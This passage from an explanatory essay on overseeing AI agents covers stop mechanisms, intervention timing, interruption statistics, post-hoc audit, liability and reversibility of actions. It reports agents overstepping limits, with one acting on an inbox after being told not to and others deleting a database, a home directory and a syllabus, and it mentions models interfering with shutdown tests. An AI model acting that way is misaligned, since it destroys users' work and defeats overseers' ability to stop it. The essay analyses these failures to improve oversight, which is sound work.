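Yue's explanation for the failure may also be incomplete. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that compaction had erased the instruction, because her question itself reminded the model of what she had said. The agent may have lost the instruction, or it may have had it and acted against it. In either case, no technical barrier kept the agent from acting on the inbox.

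Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. She was arguably too hard on herself. Testing an agent on a small inbox before trusting it with a large one is sensible, but a small inbox could not reveal a failure that appears only when the context window fills up.

### Where a stop has to act

A stop sent as an ordinary chat message is a request to the agent. The model has to read it, give it priority over the current task and then stop, and any of these steps can fail. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A dependable stop acts on something the model does not control, such as by ending the process that runs it or revoking the credentials it uses to access accounts.

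OpenClaw did have a stop of this kind. Readers told Yue that the software recognized a plain "stop" as a fixed command, but she had written longer sentences. In release notes published just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw", the exact phrase "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages to the list of commands. The phrase must still stand alone, presumably so that a message about a bus stop doesn't halt a job. The notes do not list Yue's message, "Stop don't do anything".

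The longer list is an improvement, but a frightened person still has to type the right words. A button that sends the command directly would avoid the problem.

A stop that bypasses the model can still take effect late. Before a fix in May 2026, a burst of model output in OpenClaw could delay the abort timer meant to end the run (OpenClaw, 2026). The program now pauses between pieces of output in a way that lets its abort timers go off. This kind of delay is worst when the agent is most active.

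A stop also has to last. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for a September version, eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but a problem if someone interrupted the task deliberately. Anyone who plans to stop an agent by killing its process should first check that restarting the computer does not resume the task.

Killing the agent may not stop the action. In the September file case, a script was deleting the files, and a script can keep running after the program that launched it has closed. Revoking the agent's credentials can stop more, because the service then refuses new requests from the agent and from any script using the same credentials. But it cannot cancel a request that the service has already accepted, such as the single call that wiped the PocketOS database. It also doesn't protect files on the agent's own computer, where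 the script may not need a password.

An engineer can measure how well a stop works without waiting for an accident. They can start a long deletion on a copy of the data, press stop and record when the last file disappears. The time from pressing stop to the last deletion is the machinery's part of R. Repeating the test without warning the manager also measures the human part.

### Too early or too late

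A person can partly choose how long to take over a decision, because they can act on a suspicion or wait for proof. Dekker and Woods examined this choice in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), a study of air traffic control. Planners at the time wanted pilots to pick their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would then stop directing every aircraft and manage by exception.

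No such system existed yet, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents for it. They taught the proposed rules to four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot, then gathered them in front of a mock radar display. In the incident they describe most fully, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. It has just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reports have failed too, so nobody can be sure of its height. It might land at the nearest suitable airport or carry on to its home base. The group had to solve the problem together, with no hard time limit.

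One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft. Another objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have sent the controllers too many messages to handle. They considered directing only the aircraft at the front, but then nobody would know what those behind would do, and one controller warned that "you can actually make it worse". A general warning to the other pilots would have helped little, since the controllers didn't know where the silent aircraft was going. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything at all.

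Dekker and Woods concluded that both early and late intervention are hard. Early on, an air traffic controller has little evidence that anything needs correcting or which aircraft will be affected, so the controller has to restrict many of them with little justification. Waiting provides better evidence but leaves less time to act on it. By then the controller can give detailed orders to only a few aircraft, and the situation is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods expect training to help only marginally.

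This was a small, exploratory study, and six people talking through an incident cannot show how often controllers would fail in practice. Because there was no time limit, the study also cannot show how many seconds they would have had. But the participants could not agree on when or how to step in even without time pressure, so their difficulty was not simply due to slow reactions.

Alarms do not remove the dilemma, because someone has to decide when they go off. Dekker and Woods argue that a fixed threshold typically triggers an alarm too early to mean much or too late to be useful. In the September file case, an alarm at 100 deletions would have sounded within a fifth of a second, but it would also sound during almost every ordinary clean-up, and people would soon ignore it. An alarm at 7,333 deletions would have clearly signalled trouble, but only after thousands of live files were gone.

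They recommend that the machine keep the person informed about how much difficulty it is having with the task, so that the person can look into a problem before it becomes an emergency. The file script could usefully have reported early on that the folder to be deleted contained 614 links to places outside it. That information was available before the first deletion, and the developer would have learned much more from it than from a running count.

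The dilemma is milder with many AI agents than in air traffic control. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while a controller thinks, and restricting them causes delays elsewhere. A coding agent can usually pause for a minute with almost no harm, so the developer can pause it on a mere suspicion, check the next command and let it continue if all is well.

Pausing also helps people learn. Dekker and Woods point out that an early intervention destroys the evidence of whether it was needed, because the feared event never happens. Controllers may then become more relaxed, until a close call makes them jumpy again. Someone who pauses an agent, however, can often check whether the pause was needed by reading what the agent was about to do.

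### How people interrupt agents in practice

The best public data on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and of requests that customers' own agents send to Anthropic's models. It measures Claude Code's work in turns, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

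People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

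This reading is reasonable, and the rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step instead. Part of the rise may therefore come from users making the same objections later, after the action has started.

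Most interruptions seem to be ordinary steering. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the person wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Smaller groups of people already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage is not listed as a common reason of its own, though some of the corrections may well have prevented it.

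Anthropic's study cannot show whether users' interruptions came in time, because it counts one interruption whether a user halts a deletion after one file or after 40,000. To find out, Anthropic would need to know when each harmful action began, when the harm occurred and when the interruption took effect. It would also need to count the harmful actions that nobody interrupted.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a person who needs 30 seconds to respond has only 15 seconds to spare, even if the trouble starts at the beginning. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A person has plenty of time to interrupt a turn that long, but few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes, and the harmful step may still take only a second.

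People also seem less involved in more complex work. In the data from customers' agents, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex tasks. Anthropic treats such figures as upper limits because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude classified only 0.8 percent of about a million tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls in a run would make four irreversible ones, and a person would have to stop the agent before each one to prevent it.

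Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. When an agent asks before it acts, a person can decide before the action begins instead of having to stop it in time. This only helps if the model recognizes that it is unsure. In the September file case, the agent showed no doubt about its script until the damage was done.

Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and it opposes rules that require approval of every action. This is convincing for work that people can easily test and correct. But if a deletion takes nine seconds, no user, however experienced, can intervene once the agent has sent the call.

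### Stopping safely

Stopping an agent in time can still do harm if it leaves the work half finished. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a company's website uses to reach its database. It changes the password in the database, but a manager stops it before it enters the new one on the website. The website can no longer reach the database, and customers see an error page. The manager would have done less harm by letting the agent finish or by stopping it before it changed anything.

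A safe stopping state is a point where the work can stop without harm because no step depends on another that is still missing. In the password example, stopping is safe before the first change or after the second, but not between them. When an agent deletes unrelated files one by one, stopping is safe between any two deletions, so the person should stop it as fast as possible.

Waiting for a safe state makes a stop take longer. If the next safe point is 20 seconds away, those seconds are added to R, and the agent may do further damage in the meantime. So the person has to weigh the harm from letting the agent continue against the harm from leaving the work half-finished. That is hard to do in an emergency, but the designer can often do it beforehand. An agent could have a normal stop that waits for the next safe point and an emergency stop that ends everything at once.

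Databases solve part of this problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If someone stops the agent before the group is complete, the database discards the unfinished changes. A transaction cannot recall an email already sent, and ordinary file operations usually offer no such protection.

Designers can also put the destructive step last. An agent that has to rebuild a test copy can create the new copy in a separate folder, check it and only then delete the old one. A person can stop the agent at almost any time before the deletion and lose only the time spent. If the agent deletes the old copy first, a person who steps in partway through must choose between keeping a half-deleted copy and letting the deletion continue. Deleting last still requires care, because links like those in the September case can cause the agent to delete live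 files.

Partly destroyed data can also look more complete than it is. In that case, the deletion reached the folder where Git, the version control program, keeps a project's history. InternetUA reports that the index survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. A developer who had stopped the script partway and seen that list might have thought the project was safe.

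Uncertainty about such side effects makes people slower to step in. Dekker and Woods recount a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could not easily see what the control system was doing. They did not know how their actions would interfere with its automatic corrections, and they often let problems grow. People using agents may hesitate for the same reason if nobody has told them what stopping an agent will leave behind.

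Stopping an agent can leave damage to repair, and letting the agent repair it can make the damage worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent trying to undo its own mistake during a backup mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. After an emergency stop, a person should therefore find out what has changed before the agent runs again, and cleanup commands need approval at least as much as the commands that caused the damage.

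## What can review after an action still achieve?

Once the customer database is gone, nobody can refuse or stop its deletion. The company can still find out that it happened (detection), work out why (explanation), establish who must answer for it (responsibility), restore the data or make up for its loss (remedy) and make a repeat less likely (prevention). Each has its own conditions, so a company can detect and explain the deletion and still give its customers no remedy.

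### What each result requires

Detection requires a record that the agent cannot alter. The harness or the database service should write it, because tool calls pass through both, and should immediately copy it to storage that the agent cannot access with its credentials. Engineers often include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an entry later breaks the chain. This exposes tampering but doesn't undo it, and without a second copy, someone could still delete entries from the end unnoticed. A person, or at least an alarm, also has to check the record, or the company will learn of the deletion only when customers report it.

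A log of tool calls can show which database an agent deleted and when, but to explain the deletion, an investigator also needs to know why the harness allowed it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that such a log may omit the version of the policy that allowed the calls, and warn that the explanation used to justify an action may come from the system that took it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The agent admitted fault, but "carelessness" doesn't identify a cause that an engineer could fix.

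Assigning responsibility requires a law or contract that connects the action to someone who can answer for it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers making those who design, deploy and supervise agents liable. It questions whether the usual requirement that harm be foreseeable suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. It also argues that if specialised agents were held to a higher standard than general ones, well-resourced developers might stop building them and leave the work to companies whose agents would be less reliable.

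*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two other legal routes. Under product liability, a developer may have to pay for harm from a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court may make a company give up profits it gained unjustly at other people's expense. But no established doctrine covers failures of autonomous agents, so a company may know exactly what its agent did and still not know who has to pay.

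A remedy requires someone who is both able and obliged to provide it. A hosting company may be able to restore a database but owe its customer nothing under the contract, while a small software firm may owe damages that it cannot pay. Discovery also has to come early enough:

time to discover the harm + time to start the repair < time for which repair remains possible

Suppose the company keeps its last seven nightly backups. If the agent deletes the whole database, someone will probably notice the next morning and load a clean copy. If it instead garbles a few hundred addresses and nobody notices for a week, all seven backups will contain the garbled addresses. A monthly review would then find the error only after the last clean copy was gone.

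Review can prevent a repeat of a failure only if someone has the power to change the agent's permissions, the gate or the backups. It must also explain the failure accurately, because a company that misunderstands what went wrong may protect itself against the wrong problem.

Public descriptions of agents cover records much more than repair. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents and counted how many clearly described each mechanism. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

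| Mechanism | Documents that clearly describe it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| How the agent reaches its tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where someone can step in | 6 |
| Checks that are independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

The sample is not representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail. Researchers demonstrating what an agent can do may also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Even so, the gap between 37 and 2 is large. A customer who wants to know whether anyone could repair an agent's mistake will rarely find the answer in documents like these.

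The people harmed may also need different information than the engineers do. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only which action involved them, who claimed the authority for it, which organization is responsible and how to get it corrected. A full technical log might contain none of this, and the outsider may not have access to it.

### A television series without its edit

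In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) dates the loss to five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the season to 2027.

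The agent may not have been to blame. TV4 first spoke of a "technical breakdown" and said it had not heard that AI was involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later attributed the loss to human error. She also denied that an agent had "acted independently", but Landymore (2026) notes in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this did not rule out AI altogether. Five days after the first reports, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 had investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. This account is better supported, since the claim that an agent was responsible rests on anonymous sources, but outsiders cannot check TV4's finding against a log.

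The case is therefore poor evidence about how agents behave, but it shows what people can and cannot recover after a deletion. The people involved knew within weeks at most that the edit was gone and that the backup had failed. The raw footage had survived, so Mastiff could cut the season again. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises *Aftonbladet*'s estimate of the loss as many hundreds of days of work. The editors cannot get those days back, and TV4 cannot recover its November premiere.

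A complete log would have settled the argument about AI by showing which account sent the deletion and when. It would not have restored any of the edit, because a log records that a file changed but does not keep what the file contained. Recovering the contents requires a backup or version history, and a company that has only the log has to start again.

The uncertainty about the cause also makes it unclear how to prevent another deletion. If an agent deleted the edit, Mastiff should restrict what agents can do on the server. If a person did, it should review that person's permissions and the procedure they were following. The backup needs attention either way, and Mastiff could have tested it beforehand by trying to restore a single episode.

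### What a sample of actions can find

An agent can act much faster than people can read, so a reviewer may check only a sample of its actions. Suppose the reviewer picks a share s of all actions at random and recognises every bad one in the sample. If there are k bad actions, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

With a 5 percent sample, the chances are:

| Bad actions of the same kind | Chance of finding at least one |
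|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

A reviewer who checks a random 5 percent of an agent's actions has about a 92 percent chance of finding a fault that happens 50 times, but only a 5 percent chance of finding a disaster that happens once. To have a 92 percent chance of finding that one disaster, the reviewer would need to check 92 percent of the actions.

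Repeated faults also do damage before anyone finds them. On average, the first bad action the reviewer sees is the twentieth to occur. That may be acceptable if the agent has been putting the wrong greeting on emails, because the company can apologise to 20 people and correct the template. It would be unacceptable if the agent had been sending customers' medical records to the wrong addresses.

The table also rests on the optimistic assumption that reviewers recognise every bad action they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one of 50 falls from 92 to 72 percent. The chance also depends on how they choose the sample. A reviewer who picks one day in 20 and reads everything from that day still checks about 5 percent of actions, but if all 50 bad actions happened on the same day, the chance of finding any is only 5 percent.

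Reviewers can also use a random sample to estimate how common a fault is among actions that nobody read. If a reviewer checks 400 actions and finds eight bad ones, the best estimate is that 2 percent of the agent's actions are bad, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 4 percent. Claude Code's users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic could have careful reviewers examine a random sample of accepted and refused prompts to estimate how many unwanted actions users let through.

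A company can review every deletion and payment after it happens, but only a sample of other actions. This makes it more likely to find serious mistakes, though only after they have happened. For the few actions whose damage nobody could repair, the reviewer's time would be better used approving or rejecting them beforehand.

### Patterns and consequences

Audit's one advantage over veto and interruption is that the reviewer can look at many actions together and see their results. A person at an approval screen sees one proposal and has to predict its effect. The research leader in Baum and colleagues' example could notice the neglected students only by looking at the whole week.

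Suppose an agent decides refund claims and refuses any that lack a legible receipt. Each refusal follows the rules, so a manager would approve it. A reviewer who compares 2,000 decisions might notice that the agent is far more likely to refuse a claim when the customer photographed the receipt with an older phone, although these claims are just as good. The company could then ask for a second photograph before refusing a claim, and reopen the old cases.

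Some consequences are visible only to the people affected. In *Liability for Accidents*, an overview of the economics of liability, Shavell (2008) counts the use of victims' knowledge about the harm as an advantage of liability. A customer checking a bank statement may find a double charge that the company's checks missed. But this helps only if the customer knows where to report the charge and someone at the company investigates it.

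Audit also gives reviewers evidence of how completed actions turned out. Dekker and Woods observed that early intervention can destroy this evidence. However, the actions may have harmed other people by the time a reviewer examines them.

### When paying afterwards is too weak

Governments face a similar choice with most dangerous activities. They can set safety rules beforehand, or let people act and make them pay for any harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper published in a law journal the following year, identifies four things that determine which works better:

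- whether the authorities or the people carrying out the activity know more about its risks;
- whether those people could pay in full for the harm they might do;
- whether they might escape being sued;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability is weaker than rules when injurers cannot pay or are unlikely to be sued. Economists call an injurer who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call one who never reaches court a "disappearing defendant". Both problems could easily arise with agents. A two-person company can run an agent that handles data worth far more than the company, and a victim may never find out whose agent leaked their address.

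Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts this into mathematics. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises:

x + p(x)h

Now suppose the company has assets y, and its victims sue with probability q. It can never pay more than it has, so its own expected cost is:

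x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the company has too little reason to be careful.

For example, suppose a company with $200,000 in assets runs an agent that could do $2 million of harm. A gate costing $5,000 a year would reduce the yearly chance of this harm from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. That cuts the expected harm by $16,000 a year, so the gate is well worth its cost. But the company can pay victims at most $200,000. If they have only a 50 percent chance of suing, the gate reduces the company's expected payments by just $800 a year, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

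In Shavell's model, a company takes more care as the possible harm grows, but only until the harm equals its assets. The company in the example would take no more care to prevent a $2 million loss than a $200,000 one. Liability therefore gives no further reason for care once the harm is large enough to ruin the company, and a sampled audit is also least likely to catch a single disaster.

Courts can partly correct for injurers who escape being sued. If only half of them face a suit, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take care. This doesn't help when the injurer could not pay the original amount. Shavell's overview lists other responses, including requiring minimum assets to carry out the activity, safety regulation, and liability for a party that has some control over the injurer. For AI agents, that party might be the company that supplies the model.

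*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance for the most advanced AI systems. A company with few assets would pay for its risk in advance through premiums. The insurance has to be compulsory because such a company has little reason to insure itself against damages it could never pay. Premiums will reward care only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Insurers could learn some of this from an agent's logs and permission settings, which would give the company a financial reason to keep both in order.

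Rules set beforehand also have weaknesses. In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know each company's circumstances and so has to demand the same care from everyone. A rule that required approval for every deletion would burden a student clearing out test files as much as a hospital. Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, and its administrative costs arise only when harm occurs. Shavell concludes that combining rules and liability is generally best, unless injurers are so unlikely to pay that liability adds nothing, or so certain to pay in full that rules are unnecessary.

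### The courts' test of irreparable harm

Courts also have to decide whether to act before or after a harm. They usually let people act and award damages later, but they can issue an injunction, an order to do something or refrain from it. The US Supreme Court set out the test for a permanent injunction in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The person asking for one must show that they have suffered an irreparable injury and that money would not be an adequate remedy. Courts also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. For an order before trial, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible.

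Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), English courts ask whether damages would be an adequate remedy and whether the defendant could pay them. The second question addresses Shavell's judgment-proof injurer, because a right to damages is worth little against someone with no money.

"Irreparable" has a narrower meaning in these cases than it has for an engineer. Nobody can restore the lost edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, but someone could be paid to cut it again, so a court might well consider damages adequate. If an agent published a clinic's patient records, no payment could make them private again. The reasoning behind the test suits agents well, since it limits the power to prevent an action to cases where money afterwards would not be enough.

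An injunction depends on someone foreseeing the harm. Nobody would have asked a court to protect the customer database from an agent that was supposed to be deleting test data. A gate that holds every deletion works without that foresight.

### Is audit a form of authority at all?

Review after an action cannot give anyone authority over that particular action, because it has already happened.

People behave differently when they expect a review. Developers who know that investigators will read the logs, and that customers can claim for their losses, have a reason to add a gate or test the backups before they release an agent. Shavell considers this incentive the main justification for liability. Ordinary insurance could compensate victims far more cheaply, because the legal system costs, on average, a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

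How much behaviour changes depends on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose a company takes every reasonable precaution, and its agent still causes harm once in 100,000 actions. At a million actions a year, that is about ten harms. Under negligence, the company pays for none of them and has no financial reason to use the agent less. Under strict liability, it pays for all ten and will use the agent only where the benefits outweigh the harm.

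The reply assumes that companies expect someone to discover the harm and make them pay, which Shavell's conditions call into question. Expecting a review can also lead a company to keep fewer records, since a log that explains an accident may prove the company was at fault. This is one argument for laws that require logging.

Audit gives the manager authority over what the agent does next. After reading the log, the manager can revoke the agent's credentials or require approval before every later deletion. But the customers who lost their records in the first deletion still depend on somebody being able and willing to compensate them.

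## What makes an action impossible to undo?

An action is impossible to undo when nobody can restore what it changed or make up for the loss. After most mistakes, people can still do at least one of these.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. For example, if an agent garbles a private document but the company saved a copy just before the edit, someone can undo the edit by restoring that copy.

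An action is compensable if nobody can restore the earlier state exactly but a further action can make up for the change. If an agent charges a customer by mistake, the company can refund the money, but the customer goes without it until the refund arrives. The customer's bank statement will also still show both payments. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, makes the same point about reversed bank transfers.

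An action is irreversible if its effects can be neither reversed nor made harmless. If an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the clinic can apologise and ask the stranger to delete the message, but the stranger still knows the diagnosis. If the agent had leaked a password instead, the clinic could make the stranger's knowledge useless by changing the password, but it has no similar way to change a diagnosis.

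### Cancelling a trip in reverse order

The idea of compensation comes from database research. A database usually has to lock the records involved in a transaction until the transaction ends. This causes little trouble when the transaction takes a second, but if it takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ. Each takes effect immediately and releases its records. For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating step, such as C₁ for T₁. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run. Either every step succeeds:

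T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the saga stops after some step j and the system cancels the completed steps, starting with the latest:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The reverse order matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

Suppose an agent is arranging a work trip. It books a flight and a hotel, then finds that the conference has sold out.

| Step | What the agent does | Net amount spent |
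|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Books the flight for $400 | $400 |
| T₂ | Books the hotel for $300 | $700 |
| T₃ | Tries to book the conference and fails | $700 |
| C₂ | Cancels the hotel for a full refund | $400 |
| C₁ | Cancels the flight for a refund minus a $50 fee | $50 |

The traveller no longer has any bookings, but the company has lost $50 and its card statement shows two charges and two refunds. The airline and the hotel have also learned the traveller's name and dates. Someone else may have wanted the same seat and given up.

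Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give an example of this last effect. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken. One customer books the remaining five. A second asks for three and is turned away, and then the first cancels. The cancellation frees the five seats but doesn't bring back the second customer, so the flight has 95 bookings instead of the 98 it would have had if the first customer had never booked.

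Korth and colleagues call a compensation "sound" if it leaves the database as the other transactions alone would have left it. The airline's cancellation fails this test, though they consider it acceptable. They prove that a compensation is sound if its operations commute with those of the transactions affected by the mistake, meaning their order makes no difference. Adding three bookings commutes with subtracting five, but checking whether three seats are free does not, because the answer depends on whether the five have been subtracted yet. Once other people have made decisions because of a mistake, cancelling it may not undo its consequences.

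A compensation can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a compensating program with a bug, which leaves the system unable to finish the job or cancel it. They suggest providing a second program that does the same thing differently, or having a person fix the fault. arc42's *saga pattern*, an entry in a guide to software quality, warns that a charge that seemed to have failed may go through after its refund. If a refund request gets no reply, an agent that tries again might refund the customer twice. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* therefore recommends making each compensating step idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect.

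There is little evidence on how well agents carry out such repairs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found more research on how agents store and retrieve information than on how they recover from errors in it. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested TaskVM, a system that lets users roll back an agent's work in ordinary applications. In this very small test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in only four of the six trials that required a rollback, while two comparison agents with no restore function succeeded in none of their eight trials.

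Some actions have no useful compensating action. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to correct a mistaken one and stopping payment on a mistaken cheque, but they suggest no remedy for a fired missile.

### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
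- The responsible party can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A company can easily meet some of these and not the others. It may have a perfect backup that only its hosting provider can load, so recovery depends on the provider's support desk. Or an agent may put the wrong price on a website, and the company may restore the page from its own records an hour later, after customers have already ordered at the wrong price.

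A company can meet the recording requirement by having the harness save a copy before each edit. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, an edit counts as restorable only once the harness has confirmed that the copy exists. When they made the copy unavailable in tests, the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. A saved copy cannot undo disclosure, because people who have read a file still know its contents after it is restored.

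### Five classes and 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi turn these requirements into five classes and apply them to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three requirements for exact restoration | 31 | 5.8% |
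| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, 57 percent are in R4. That share is high partly because each label reflects the broadest effect a tool can have. A tool that can run any command that changes a database is in R4, even though people often use it for small, reversible corrections. Separate rules can lower the class of a particular call when its details show that it is safer.

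The labels are also only drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft label, while 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong, because it overlooked that a browser search tool could also write a file.

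The review and the draft agreed far more often at the ends of the scale than in the middle:

| Draft class | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|
| R0 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 30 of 34 |

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it exaggerates the disagreement across the whole registry. If each class counts in proportion to its size, the review matches about 74 percent of the labels. With the same weighting, the share of irreversible tools rises from 21.5 to about 31 percent, because the review moved many tools up to R4.

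The near-total disagreement over R1 matters most in practice because actions in that class are supposed to be fully reversible. Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change. The draft labels do not account for incidental notifications, such as an automatic email telling colleagues that a file has changed. A reviewer who counts that email as disclosure will put the same edit in a more severe class.

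### When an undo erases a colleague's work

Suppose an agent puts the wrong delivery times in a shared document at 10:00. At 10:20, a colleague adds a paragraph about returns. At 11:00, the manager notices the agent's error and restores the copy saved at 9:59. This removes the wrong delivery times but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

Garcia-Molina and Salem identified this problem in 1987. To cancel an airline booking, a program should subtract one from the current number of reservations. If it restored the number from before the booking, it would erase from the count any reservations other people had made since.

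Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, then tries to remove only the agent's change.

| Method | Nobody edited the file later | Someone edited another paragraph | Someone edited the same line |
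|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole copy | Restores the original | Erases the later work | Erases the later work |
| Restore only if unchanged | Restores the original | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Restores the original | Removes the error and keeps the later work | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. The edits came one after another, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone types during the restoration.

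When a method leaves the file alone, the agent's mistake stays until a person fixes it. That is usually better than erasing a colleague's work, because the manager knows about the mistake, while the colleague may not notice for weeks that a paragraph is missing. Similarly, if a colleague edits a document while the agent is working, Yang and colleagues' TaskVM shows the differences as conflicts for the user to settle.

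Undoing an agent's mistake can destroy work that someone else has done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the new row, a loss that comparing the database with its original state would not reveal. A proper test of an undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

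An undo command can even remove the wrong person's work. In another test, the agent made a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, and a colleague then made a newer one. The command that would normally have undone the agent's commit instead removed the colleague's from the current history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work was recoverable, but only by someone who realised what had happened.

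### Why a command has no fixed class

The same command may be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another, depending partly on who has to undo it. An employee who deletes a shared folder may have to ask an administrator to restore it, which would put the deletion in R3. If the administrator deletes the folder and can restore it alone, the deletion could be in R1.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the interface. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, then closed and reopened the tab. Unsaved drafts in a plain text box returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, though the Safari tests used a different method, which may explain some of the difference. Unsaved drafts in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting such as bold type, were lost in all three browsers. If the page had been saving the text to the computer after every change, the draft always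 returned. Labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore be wrong for some of these cases.

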